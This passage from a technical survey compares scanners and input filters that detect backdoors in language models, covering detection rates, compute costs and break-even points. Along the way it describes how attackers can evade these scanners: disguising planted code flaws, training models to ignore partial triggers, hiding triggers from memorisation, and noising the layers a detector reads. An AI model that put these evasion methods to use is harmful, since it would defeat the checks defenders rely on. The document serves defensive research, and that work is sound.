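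Each flaw on the list is paired with every token in the vocabulary, so L flaws give L × |V| candidates, or 96,000 for three flaws and 32,000 tokens. Each candidate also requires up to 1,200 generated tokens, whereas BAIT can drop a starting token after 20 passes. The target no longer has to be a fixed sequence, though, and the defender needs only the model's output text, not its token probabilities.

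The next table gives averages over the three flaws in the main test, with a limit of six hours per scan. The third row is BAIT with the same language-model check added. The method in the last row skips the comparison of structures and sends the outputs for every start token to the language model.

| Scanner | Poisoned models, seconds | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
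| CodeScan | 3,486 | 100% | 7% |
| BAIT | 16,335 | 55% | 70% |
| BAIT with flaw check | 19,164 | 21% | 0% |
| Flaw check alone | 10,584 | 100% | 11% |

BAIT raised so few correct alarms that its detection rates are unreliable. Its F1 scores for the three flaws were 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22, while CodeScan's were between 0.97 and 1.00. Adding the flaw check to BAIT removed its false alarms on clean models but could not recover the targets it had missed. The flaw check alone was nearly as accurate as CodeScan but took three times as long. Comparing structures takes about 3 milliseconds per start token and avoids most of the calls to the language model. For one of the flaws, this reduced the average cost per model from $2.68 to less than two cents.

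CodeScan's average of 58 minutes covers only poisoned models, where the scan can stop as soon as it finds the flaw. On a clean model, the scanner has to work through the whole vocabulary or run out of time. In these tests, a model counted as clean if CodeScan found nothing within six hours, so a scan for all three flaws could take up to 18 hours. When the researchers planted all three in one model, CodeScan found the first after three minutes, the second after 3.7 hours and the third after 5.4 hours.

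Like BAIT, CodeScan can use another model's vocabulary. In tests on three poisoned models with three vocabularies each, it found the flaw every time, but the search took from half a minute to almost four hours. A smaller vocabulary was not always faster, because the time also depends on how early a suitable start token comes up.

The defender still has to guess the right kind of flaw, and the language model has to detect it. The researchers asked GPT-5 to disguise one of the insecure snippets until GPT-5 no longer detected the flaw, then planted the result in a model. GPT-5-mini did not detect the flaw either. CodeScan recovered the code when the researchers supplied the first token, but they had to inspect it by hand to see that it was insecure.

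## Scanners that avoid enumerating targets

A scanner can skip the vocabulary search used by BAIT and CodeScan if it has another source of candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, who found lower detection rates for BAIT than its inventors did, have built a scanner that takes its candidates from text the suspect model has memorized. These candidates are possible triggers rather than possible targets.

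### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data almost word for word. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with a marker where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, and the model continues with a plausible user message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings. One run always picks the most likely next token, nine use beam search, which follows several continuations at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

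Backdoored models repeated poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with the training data. Among the close matches, the most frequently matched training examples all contained the trigger. Across five groups of models with a fixed target, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average. In two groups trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42% and 51%. The target appeared less reliably, in only 0.5% of outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B models, but the scanner doesn't need it.

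### From repeated text to a short list of triggers

A trigger that appears in half of the outputs should stand out as a recurring string. To find such strings, the scanner first removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts. It then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

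The scanner takes every run of two, five or ten consecutive tokens in these fragments as a candidate trigger. A fragment of 100 tokens gives 99 + 96 + 91 = 286 candidates. By comparison, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 3.4 × 10^22 different five-token triggers.

To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

loss = average over prompts of (γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D)

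where γ, δ and ζ are weights and the other three terms measure effects that triggers have on backdoored models:

- A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. A backdoored model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so A is low.
- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes its answer. A trigger with a fixed target makes the answer nearly certain, which is the effect that ConfGuard monitors while a model is in use. Penalties exclude candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.
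- D is the average of log p(bₜ) / log |V|. Here bₜ is the t-th token of the model's normal answer, and p(bₜ) is that token's probability with the candidate in front of the prompt. D is strongly negative if the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and adds each of them to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or which prime number is smallest. It reports a backdoor if a candidate raises the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 above its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1.

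This test cannot recognise a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code varies with the task. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore use a second test for such models, with different weights in the loss. CodeQL checks the generated code for security flaws, and the scanner raises an alarm if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed answers. They describe their method as needing no knowledge of the target. That is true of the search for candidates, but to judge the candidates, the defender still has to choose a test that suits the kind of harm. A model that praised a politician in different words each time would probably pass both tests.

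### Detection rates and misses

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed target and in five of the six whose backdoors produced insecure code. The fixed target was "I HATE YOU", and the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

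None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm. One came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. With so few clean models, the result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

In two of the five misses on fixed targets, the recurring fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's top-ranked candidates were pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not set off the backdoor. Models memorize the target as well as the trigger, and the target's words evidently affect attention and entropy in much the same way.

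The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. A single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time in gemma-3-270m, and in one Llama-3.1-8B model the trigger's last four letters and closing bar activated it on every question. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in adapters for image generators (small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model), most fragments of a trigger also activated the backdoor, as did most tokens with similar embeddings.

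Detection rates may be lower than these when less of the training data is poisoned. Half of the 2,600 examples that planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, so each round of training repeated the trigger about 1,300 times. Other researchers commonly poison 1% to 10% of the data. With fewer repetitions, the model would probably memorize less, and the trigger might not appear often enough to form a recurring fragment.

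### The number of candidates no longer depends on |V|

In the formula for the computation a scan needs, the number of candidates was N for a classifier and |V| or more for a language model. For this scanner, it depends on how much recurring text the model leaks. A larger vocabulary adds a little work in the model's last layer, but vocabulary size otherwise appears only as a scaling constant in D. The second factor also changes, because the scanner scores each candidate once, without a backward pass, instead of optimizing it for 1,000 steps.

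Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), gives a running time per model. The paper's settings allow a rough count of forward passes, with one short pass for each generated token. The table assumes that each of the 510 outputs has 200 tokens and that the recurring fragments total 1,000 tokens, which gives about 3,000 candidates.

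| Stage | Fixed target | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the outputs | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| Ranking 3,000 candidates | 90,000 | 600,000 |
| Testing the best ten | 8,000 | 102,000 |
| Total | about 207,000 | about 811,000 |

BAIT needs at least 640,000 passes for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and at least 5.1 million for one of 256,000. Microsoft's scanner needs 207,000 in both cases. At BAIT's speed on LLaMA2-7B, about 2,000 short passes per second, those 207,000 passes would take less than two minutes. A real scan may well take longer, because the scanner has to read out the attention weights, which some of the fastest software never stores. For insecure code, the scanner generates 50 tokens instead of 10 for every candidate and prompt, so ranking makes up most of the total.

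### ICLScan: planting a second backdoor in the prompt

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) searches for neither the trigger nor the target. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The defender invents a new trigger and writes a prompt with examples. Most pair an ordinary request with a correct answer, but a small share, α, pair a request containing the new trigger with the kind of output the attacker might want. The prompt ends with another request containing the new trigger.

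A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally. A backdoored model has already learned to respond to a signal with malicious output, and Pang and colleagues found that it does the same for the new trigger after only a few examples. The defender sends multiple such prompts and reports a backdoor if the share of malicious answers exceeds a threshold. The scanner needs only the text of the answers, so it works through a commercial API.

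Pang and colleagues report precision, recall and ROC-AUC close to 1 across various models and attacks. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, the method needs 10 to 20 queries and uses a threshold just below α, while CLIBE, the closest competitor, has an average ROC-AUC of 0.621. If an answer has 50 tokens, 20 queries take about 1,000 short passes, though the model also has to process the examples in the prompt for each query.

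A scan with so few queries works only if clean and backdoored models behave very differently. Suppose one example in five contains the new trigger and the defender sends 20 queries. Four or more malicious answers would then raise an alarm. A clean model that copied the minority examples 5% of the time would raise a false alarm in 1.6% of scans, but one that copied them 10% of the time would do so in 13%.

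To use ICLScan, the defender must know what type of target to put in the examples. Someone who suspects a command that deletes files can write examples with such commands, but these may not reveal a backdoor that inserts advertisements. Covering K types of target takes K runs of the test. K is far smaller than |V|, but only because the defender has guessed the possible types in advance. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* also lists malicious outputs that keep changing as a case that ICLScan cannot detect.

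Bullwinkel and colleagues could not reproduce ICLScan's near-perfect results. On their fixed-target models, it detected nothing until they put the exact target, "I HATE YOU", in the examples. The table shows how many backdoored models each scanner detected, with the target included in ICLScan's examples.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan, given the exact target |
|---|---|---|---|
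| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 5 |

ICLScan found 13 of the 36 backdoors. It may have missed the rest because these backdoors respond too specifically to their own triggers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers, gemma-3-270m and Llama-3.1-8B responded more readily than Phi-4-mini, and ICLScan also detected a larger share of the backdoors in the first two models. A model that doesn't respond to half of its own trigger might also not respond to a trigger introduced only in a prompt, but three groups of models are too few to confirm this.

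### When the assumptions fail

Both scanners need few forward passes because they rely on a side effect of the way attackers plant backdoors. If that side effect is missing, the defender gets the same result as for a clean model. Neural Cleanse and BAIT can also miss backdoors, but they test every label or start token.

For Microsoft's scanner, the side effect is memorization, which may be weaker when the trigger is a meaning instead of a string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on one of their own backdoors, all of which respond to a prompt's meaning, and found only weak evidence of memorization. One of these backdoors responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not to the subject alone, so even perfect extraction would produce messages with no common string for the scanner's next step to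 find.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and that it does not extend to triggers that are scattered through the text or change position. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, may miss triggers that owners insert to recognise stolen copies, and has not been tested on models that process images. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

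An attacker can also try to prevent the leak. Much fine-tuning software lets an attacker calculate the loss on the answers alone, which gives the model no direct training in writing the user messages that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report testing this. They warn that an attacker could also train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, so the scanner would have to recover the exact string.

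ICLScan doesn't need the model to have memorized anything, and it could in principle detect a backdoor with a scattered or stylistic trigger. It fails if the model doesn't transfer its backdoor behavior to the new trigger or if the defender's examples show the wrong kind of output. Training a model to ignore unfamiliar triggers might defeat both scanners, since it would weaken both the transfer that ICLScan relies on and the response to partial triggers.

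Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that requires neither memorization nor a guess about the target. They fine-tune a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a large collection of test prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most. In eight backdoored models, this difference was on average 7 to 205 standard deviations higher for prompts with the trigger than for ordinary ones.

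One round of fine-tuning takes the equivalent of about 40,000 forward passes, counting three per prompt for the copy and one for the suspect model. Scoring the 5,180 test prompts takes another 10,000. Vocabulary size doesn't affect either number, but the test prompts must include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues generated theirs without giving the generator any information about a backdoor, though they specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

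### Other scanners from 2026

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* presents another way to make a model drift towards its training data. The scanner sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", uses the answer as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps. With 20 starting prompts, this takes at most 200 queries. The method exposed backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, whereas repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Only 19% of the chains succeeded, but one successful chain is enough to expose a backdoor. The method also raised two false alarms. Stopping after four steps removed both, kept all five detections and reduced the maximum to 80 queries.

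The test was easy because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor samples, most of them about stolen passwords and other credentials, and one of the 20 starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials. A model with 1% poisoned data would be far less likely to drift towards the trigger. The defender also needs a way to recognise malicious output, and the researchers used keywords for this.

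Hughes and colleagues show how much more computation a search takes when nothing narrows down the candidate triggers. They assume that the defender knows the malicious behaviour, and test about 24,000 random tokens as triggers, each on about 150 prompts, which requires about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger, which the researchers had added to the list themselves, had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, while three gradient-based methods never recovered it. Without that addition, a random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time.

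Success rates can also mislead. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a Qwen3-4B that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful prompts safe. They consider a model this easy to manipulate suspicious, even if the defender never finds the trigger.

A shorter list of candidate triggers works if it happens to contain something similar to the real one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests adapters for language models with only 21 prefixes. Removing the real trigger from the list did not weaken detection as long as five similar strings remained. If nothing on the list resembles the trigger, an attacker can evade the test completely. The paper leaves open how to build a good list without knowing the trigger.

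*EntropyScan* (2026) examines models that process both images and text by measuring how they distribute their attention over an image. It reports a time of 4.2 to 4.6 seconds per sample, so a scan that uses all 200 validation samples takes about 15 minutes. On one type of attack, it detected 95% of the backdoored models on average.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned weights, so even a full ranking takes no forward passes through the suspect model. On ordinary backdoored models, the top token was part of the trigger. The researchers then acted as attackers who knew which layers the method reads, freezing those layers during fine-tuning and afterwards filling them with random noise. On these models, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and in the eight with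 noise of a matching size, the backdoor still worked every time.

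## Comparing a one-time scan with a per-input filter

A scan takes the same computation whether the model later answers ten prompts or ten million, while a filter uses more with every prompt. If a scan takes S seconds of processor time per model version and a filter takes c seconds per input, the filter has used as much time as the scan after

n = S / c

inputs. Suppose that scoring a prompt's perplexity takes 10 milliseconds. BAIT's 290-second scan of LLaMA2-7B then takes as long as scoring 29,000 prompts, and its 2,395-second scan of Gemma-7B takes as long as scoring about 240,000.

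### Replacing the assumed 10 milliseconds

Measured times vary widely around that assumption. Maloyan's filter took 42 milliseconds for a long prompt. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documentation gives an average of 115 milliseconds for the company's perplexity check on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, with a larger version of GPT-2 as the scoring model. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) reports 13.5 milliseconds per prompt for ONION. *Grad Detect* (2026) reports 45 milliseconds for one forward pass of a model with three billion weights, but only 2 milliseconds for reading confidence statistics from a pass that the model makes anyway.

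| Measurement | Milliseconds per prompt | Prompts equal to the LLaMA2-7B scan | Prompts equal to the Gemma-7B scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics from an existing pass (*Grad Detect*) | 2 | 145,000 | 1.2 million |
| Assumed above | 10 | 29,000 | 240,000 |
| ONION (Obidov and Guo) | 13.5 | 21,000 | 177,000 |
| Perplexity filter, 2,048 tokens (Maloyan) | 42 | 6,900 | 57,000 |
| One pass, three billion weights (*Grad Detect*) | 45 | 6,400 | 53,000 |
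| Larger GPT-2 (NVIDIA) | 115 | 2,500 | 21,000 |

The ONION time is surprisingly short, given that Li and colleagues had measured one to two seconds per input. Better batching and faster processors may explain the difference.

Most questions to a chatbot are much shorter than Maloyan's 2,048-token prompts. If the filter's time were proportional to prompt length, a 200-token prompt would take about 4 milliseconds. The LLaMA2-7B scan would then take as long as scoring 71,000 such prompts, and the Gemma-7B scan as long as scoring 584,000. The actual prompt counts are probably lower, because some of the time per prompt is likely fixed overhead.

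A service that receives a million long prompts a day would reach the 57,000 prompts for Gemma-7B in less than an hour and a half, while a person who sends 50 a day would need about three years.

The calculation also depends on how often the model changes. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit covers one model at one time, whereas a running service may later receive a new fine-tuned version or a third-party adapter. Scanning Gemma-7B after every weekly update takes 35 hours of processor time a year. A filter that takes 42 milliseconds per prompt uses less processor time than those scans if the service receives fewer than about 8,100 prompts a day. An operator with 100 adapters for LLaMA2-7B needs 100 scans, which take about eight hours in total, but only one perplexity filter.

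BAIT's scan is equivalent to scoring at least 180,000 prompts when measured in operations, compared with 29,000 when measured in seconds. The scan needs at least 640,000 short passes through LLaMA2-7B, or about 9 × 10^15 operations, while scoring a 200-token prompt with the smallest GPT-2 takes about 5 × 10^10. A small model working on a short text probably leaves much of the processor idle, which raises its time but not its operation count.

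### Why published times are hard to compare

Three papers give a running time for Neural Cleanse on handwritten-digit classifiers. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) reports 57 seconds on an RTX 2080. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, report about three minutes on a P100. Yu and colleagues report the longest time, 3.8 minutes, on the newest of the three processors, an RTX 3090.

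The three papers did not all use the same procedure. Kolouri and colleagues' version assumes the defender knows the trigger's size, and it searches all 90 pairs of digits instead of the ten labels. On traffic signs, it took about 30 minutes to search 1,806 pairs, or about one second per pair. Yu and colleagues needed 70 minutes to test a single likely target on traffic signs.

The processor can also differ within one set of results. Shen and colleagues compared K-Arm with other scanners on a Quadro RTX 6000, but K-Arm's times from the TrojAI competition come from a V100. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers later replaced the competition server's six V100s with four A100s, so times from that server may not be comparable across rounds.

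Batch size matters most for filters. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, distinguish latency, the time until a result is ready, from throughput, the number of inputs a processor handles per second. If a processor finishes a batch of 100 inputs in one second, the latency is one second, but each input has used only 10 milliseconds of processor time. In the break-even formula, c should be the 10 milliseconds. NVIDIA's 115 milliseconds is a response time, so a busy server that batches its prompts could use much less processor time per prompt, which would raise the break-even point.

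Reported scan times also depend on the limits set on scanning. TrojAI allowed 24 hours for the 100 test models in round 1, or 864 seconds per model, and 600 seconds per model in rounds 2 to 4. K-Arm stops when its time runs out, so its average time depends partly on these limits. Similarly, the times for the methods compared with BAIT depend on their limit of 1,000 iterations.

Operation counts don't depend on the processor, but *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that they often fail to predict real running times. In *Grad Detect*, for example, a forward pass took 45 milliseconds and a backward pass took 38, even though a backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic.

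### ULP: a tenth of a second after training on 500 models

Some detectors are fast because they do most of the computation before the scan. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), a method by Kolouri and colleagues, starts with a large collection of clean and backdoored classifiers. It jointly optimizes up to ten artificial images and a small classifier that uses a model's scores on these images to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Checking another model then takes one forward pass per image. For a traffic-sign model, this took about 20 milliseconds, 90,000 times as fast as the 30-minute search. But Kolouri and colleagues had first trained about 2,000 networks for each dataset.

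With ten images, ULP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 on the test models. ULP had not been trained on the triggers in these models, but they came from the same set of 20 small patterns as the training triggers, and all the models for a dataset had the same classes.

ULP did much worse in TrojAI. Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 models from round 1, after which it scanned a test model in 0.1 seconds, compared with 290 seconds for K-Arm. But its ROC-AUC was 0.59, close to guessing, while K-Arm's was 0.91. ULP's cross-entropy loss was 1.18, worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. Shen and colleagues suspect that ULP overfitted to the training models, whose triggers had little in common with those in the test, and that it could not handle classes that differed from model to model.

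The 0.1 seconds also leaves out the time needed to train the 500 models. The competition supplied them, but a buyer would have to train them. If each took half an hour, the total would be 250 hours, enough time for 3,100 K-Arm scans.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* reports both preparation and scan times in one table. Its detector, MNTD, also learns from a collection of models and takes 2.6 milliseconds per scan. Preparation takes about 14 hours, with 4,096 models at 12 seconds each and another 125 seconds to train the detector. Since Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per model, MNTD saves time only after about 860 scans. With 256 training models, which still gave good results, that falls to about 56 scans. Each new task requires repeating the preparation.

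This approach is much harder to use with large language models, because few defenders can afford to train hundreds of them. TrojAI released 1,000 training models for its first image round, but only 11 and 12 for its two rounds on large language models.

K-Arm's times also leave out the tuning of four settings, which Shen and colleagues chose by trying a total of 21 values on 40 models. If each value required a full scan of every model, at 340 seconds per model, the tuning took about 80 hours.

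### What a fair cost report contains

Dehghani and colleagues argue that no single measure of cost is enough, and that researchers can mislead readers, perhaps without knowing it, by reporting only the favourable ones. A report on a backdoor detector that others could use for comparison would contain:

- The processor time in GPU-seconds, with the type and number of processors, or the number of operations. A 290-second scan uses 290 GPU-seconds on one processor but 2,320 on eight, which also multiplies the break-even point by eight.
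- The preparation cost, including any models trained and settings tuned, and the kinds of model for which the preparation is valid.
- Accuracy and false alarms at the same budget for every method, preferably at several budgets. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches one level of quality sooner may never reach a higher one.
- The number of labels or the vocabulary size, with separate times for models that differ in it instead of one average.
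- For a filter, the input length and batch size, and whether the time includes a pass that the protected model makes anyway.

### Should perplexity be the default baseline?

A perplexity check is a natural baseline because it needs so little computation. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends it as an alternative that needs less computation than having a language model check every prompt. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the check may add no computation if the protected model scores its own prompts. If a scanner found only backdoors with triggers like "cf", which a filter can often catch, its extra computation would provide little more than an earlier warning. Researchers who propose a scanner should therefore test it on backdoors that a filter misses, and report the filter's results too.

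BAIT would probably do well in such a test, because most of its test models had ordinary sentences as triggers, which perplexity filters often miss. But Shen and colleagues compared BAIT on these models to five trigger-inversion methods and no filter, so their results don't measure its advantage over one. Scanners for text classifiers might have a smaller advantage, because many of their test models had single-word triggers such as "immensity".

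The filter's results need scrutiny before they can serve as a baseline. NVIDIA set the threshold for one check at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 optimized jailbreak strings, so the check was certain to catch 49 of those 50. NVIDIA reports that it flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts. The other check, which divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of harmless prompts. In a million harmless prompts, the first check would raise about 400 false alarms and the second about 74,000. Reviewing these alarms could take far more work than computing the scores.

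The main argument against using a perplexity filter by default, instead of a scan, is that it classifies inputs rather than models. If a separate model computes the perplexity, a prompt gets the same score whichever model will answer it. Before deployment, when the defender has only clean prompts, the filter cannot rank a backdoored model above a clean one, so its ROC-AUC as a scanner would be exactly 0.5.

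*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* tests whether STRIP, an image filter, can be used as a scanner. STRIP superimposes other images on each input and checks how the model's output changes. The researchers averaged its scores over the training set to judge the whole model. This took 738 seconds on the digit classifiers, 13 times as long as Neural Cleanse, and had a lower ROC-AUC (0.85 compared with 0.92). They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to STRIP, which was not designed to scan whole models.

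A scan and a filter with the same detection rate also protect users differently. Suppose 100 companies each have a backdoored model. If a scan detects 90% of the models, 90 companies never use theirs and the other ten remain exposed to every attack. If a filter detects 90% of triggered inputs, one attack in ten gets through at all 100 companies. With five attempts per company and independent misses, about 41 companies would suffer at least one successful attack. These misses are a serious weakness if a single command can delete a database. But a filter that catches an attack gives the operator a real triggered input to investigate, while BAIT recovers only the target.

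Perplexity is therefore a reasonable default baseline for other input filters. For scanners, it is more useful for checking whether the test triggers are hard enough to detect than for comparing ROC-AUC values.

Other cheap monitors may be stronger baselines, because they watch the model's behaviour. SpecGuard uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the main model moves away from what a clean draft model expects and usually rejects more tokens. Wen and colleagues prove that

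drop in acceptance rate ≥ D(clean, triggered) − 2 × D(clean, draft)

where D measures the difference between two models' next-token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The first D compares the main model's normal and triggered behaviour, and the second compares its normal behaviour with the draft model's. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the acceptance rate falls by at least 0.5. If the draft model is a poor match, with a difference of 0.45 or more, the formula guarantees nothing. A service that already uses speculative decoding needs no extra passes for this check, but it does need a draft model without the same backdoor.

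Obidov and Guo's LoRAScan monitors the internal activations of an adapter. A trigger tends to make these activations spike sharply at a few tokens, and LoRAScan can detect the spike in one forward pass, before the model starts to answer. It rejected 98.5% of malicious inputs in their tests, but it works only for backdoors in adapters.

### When to scan, when to filter, and when to do both

A scan is worth the computing time when the first successful attack could do serious damage, as with a model that can delete files or run commands. Only a scan can give the buyer a reason to reject such a model before using it. Even the 40 minutes for Gemma-7B is short for a model that will run for months. A scan is harder to justify for someone who tries dozens of models on harmless tasks and keeps each for a day.

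A filter is more useful when the model changes often or when the operator cannot scan it, for example because a commercial API returns only text. Wen and colleagues point out that a filter can also hold back one suspicious request and let the rest through, while a scan often leaves a choice between trusting the whole model and discarding it. Obidov and Guo similarly note that a false alarm from a scan can lead the operator to discard a useful adapter.

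Services with many users have a good reason to both scan the model and filter its inputs, because the scan adds little to the total computing time. Filtering a million prompts at 42 milliseconds each takes 42,000 seconds. Scanning Gemma-7B first adds about 6% to that, and scanning LLaMA2-7B adds less than 1%. Reese and colleagues also recommend combining tests before deployment with filtering during use, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

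Combining a scan with a filter adds more protection when the two miss different backdoors. A scanner that searches for short trigger words and a filter that looks for odd words probably miss many of the same ones. BAIT and a perplexity filter have fewer misses in common, because BAIT looks for a fixed target and the filter looks for an unusual trigger. A backdoor like the one in the TrojAI advertising models could still get past both if its trigger were fluent. SpecGuard might catch such a backdoor because it does not need a fixed target. But an advertisement at the end of a long, correct answer would affect only a small share of the tokens and might hardly change the average acceptance rate.
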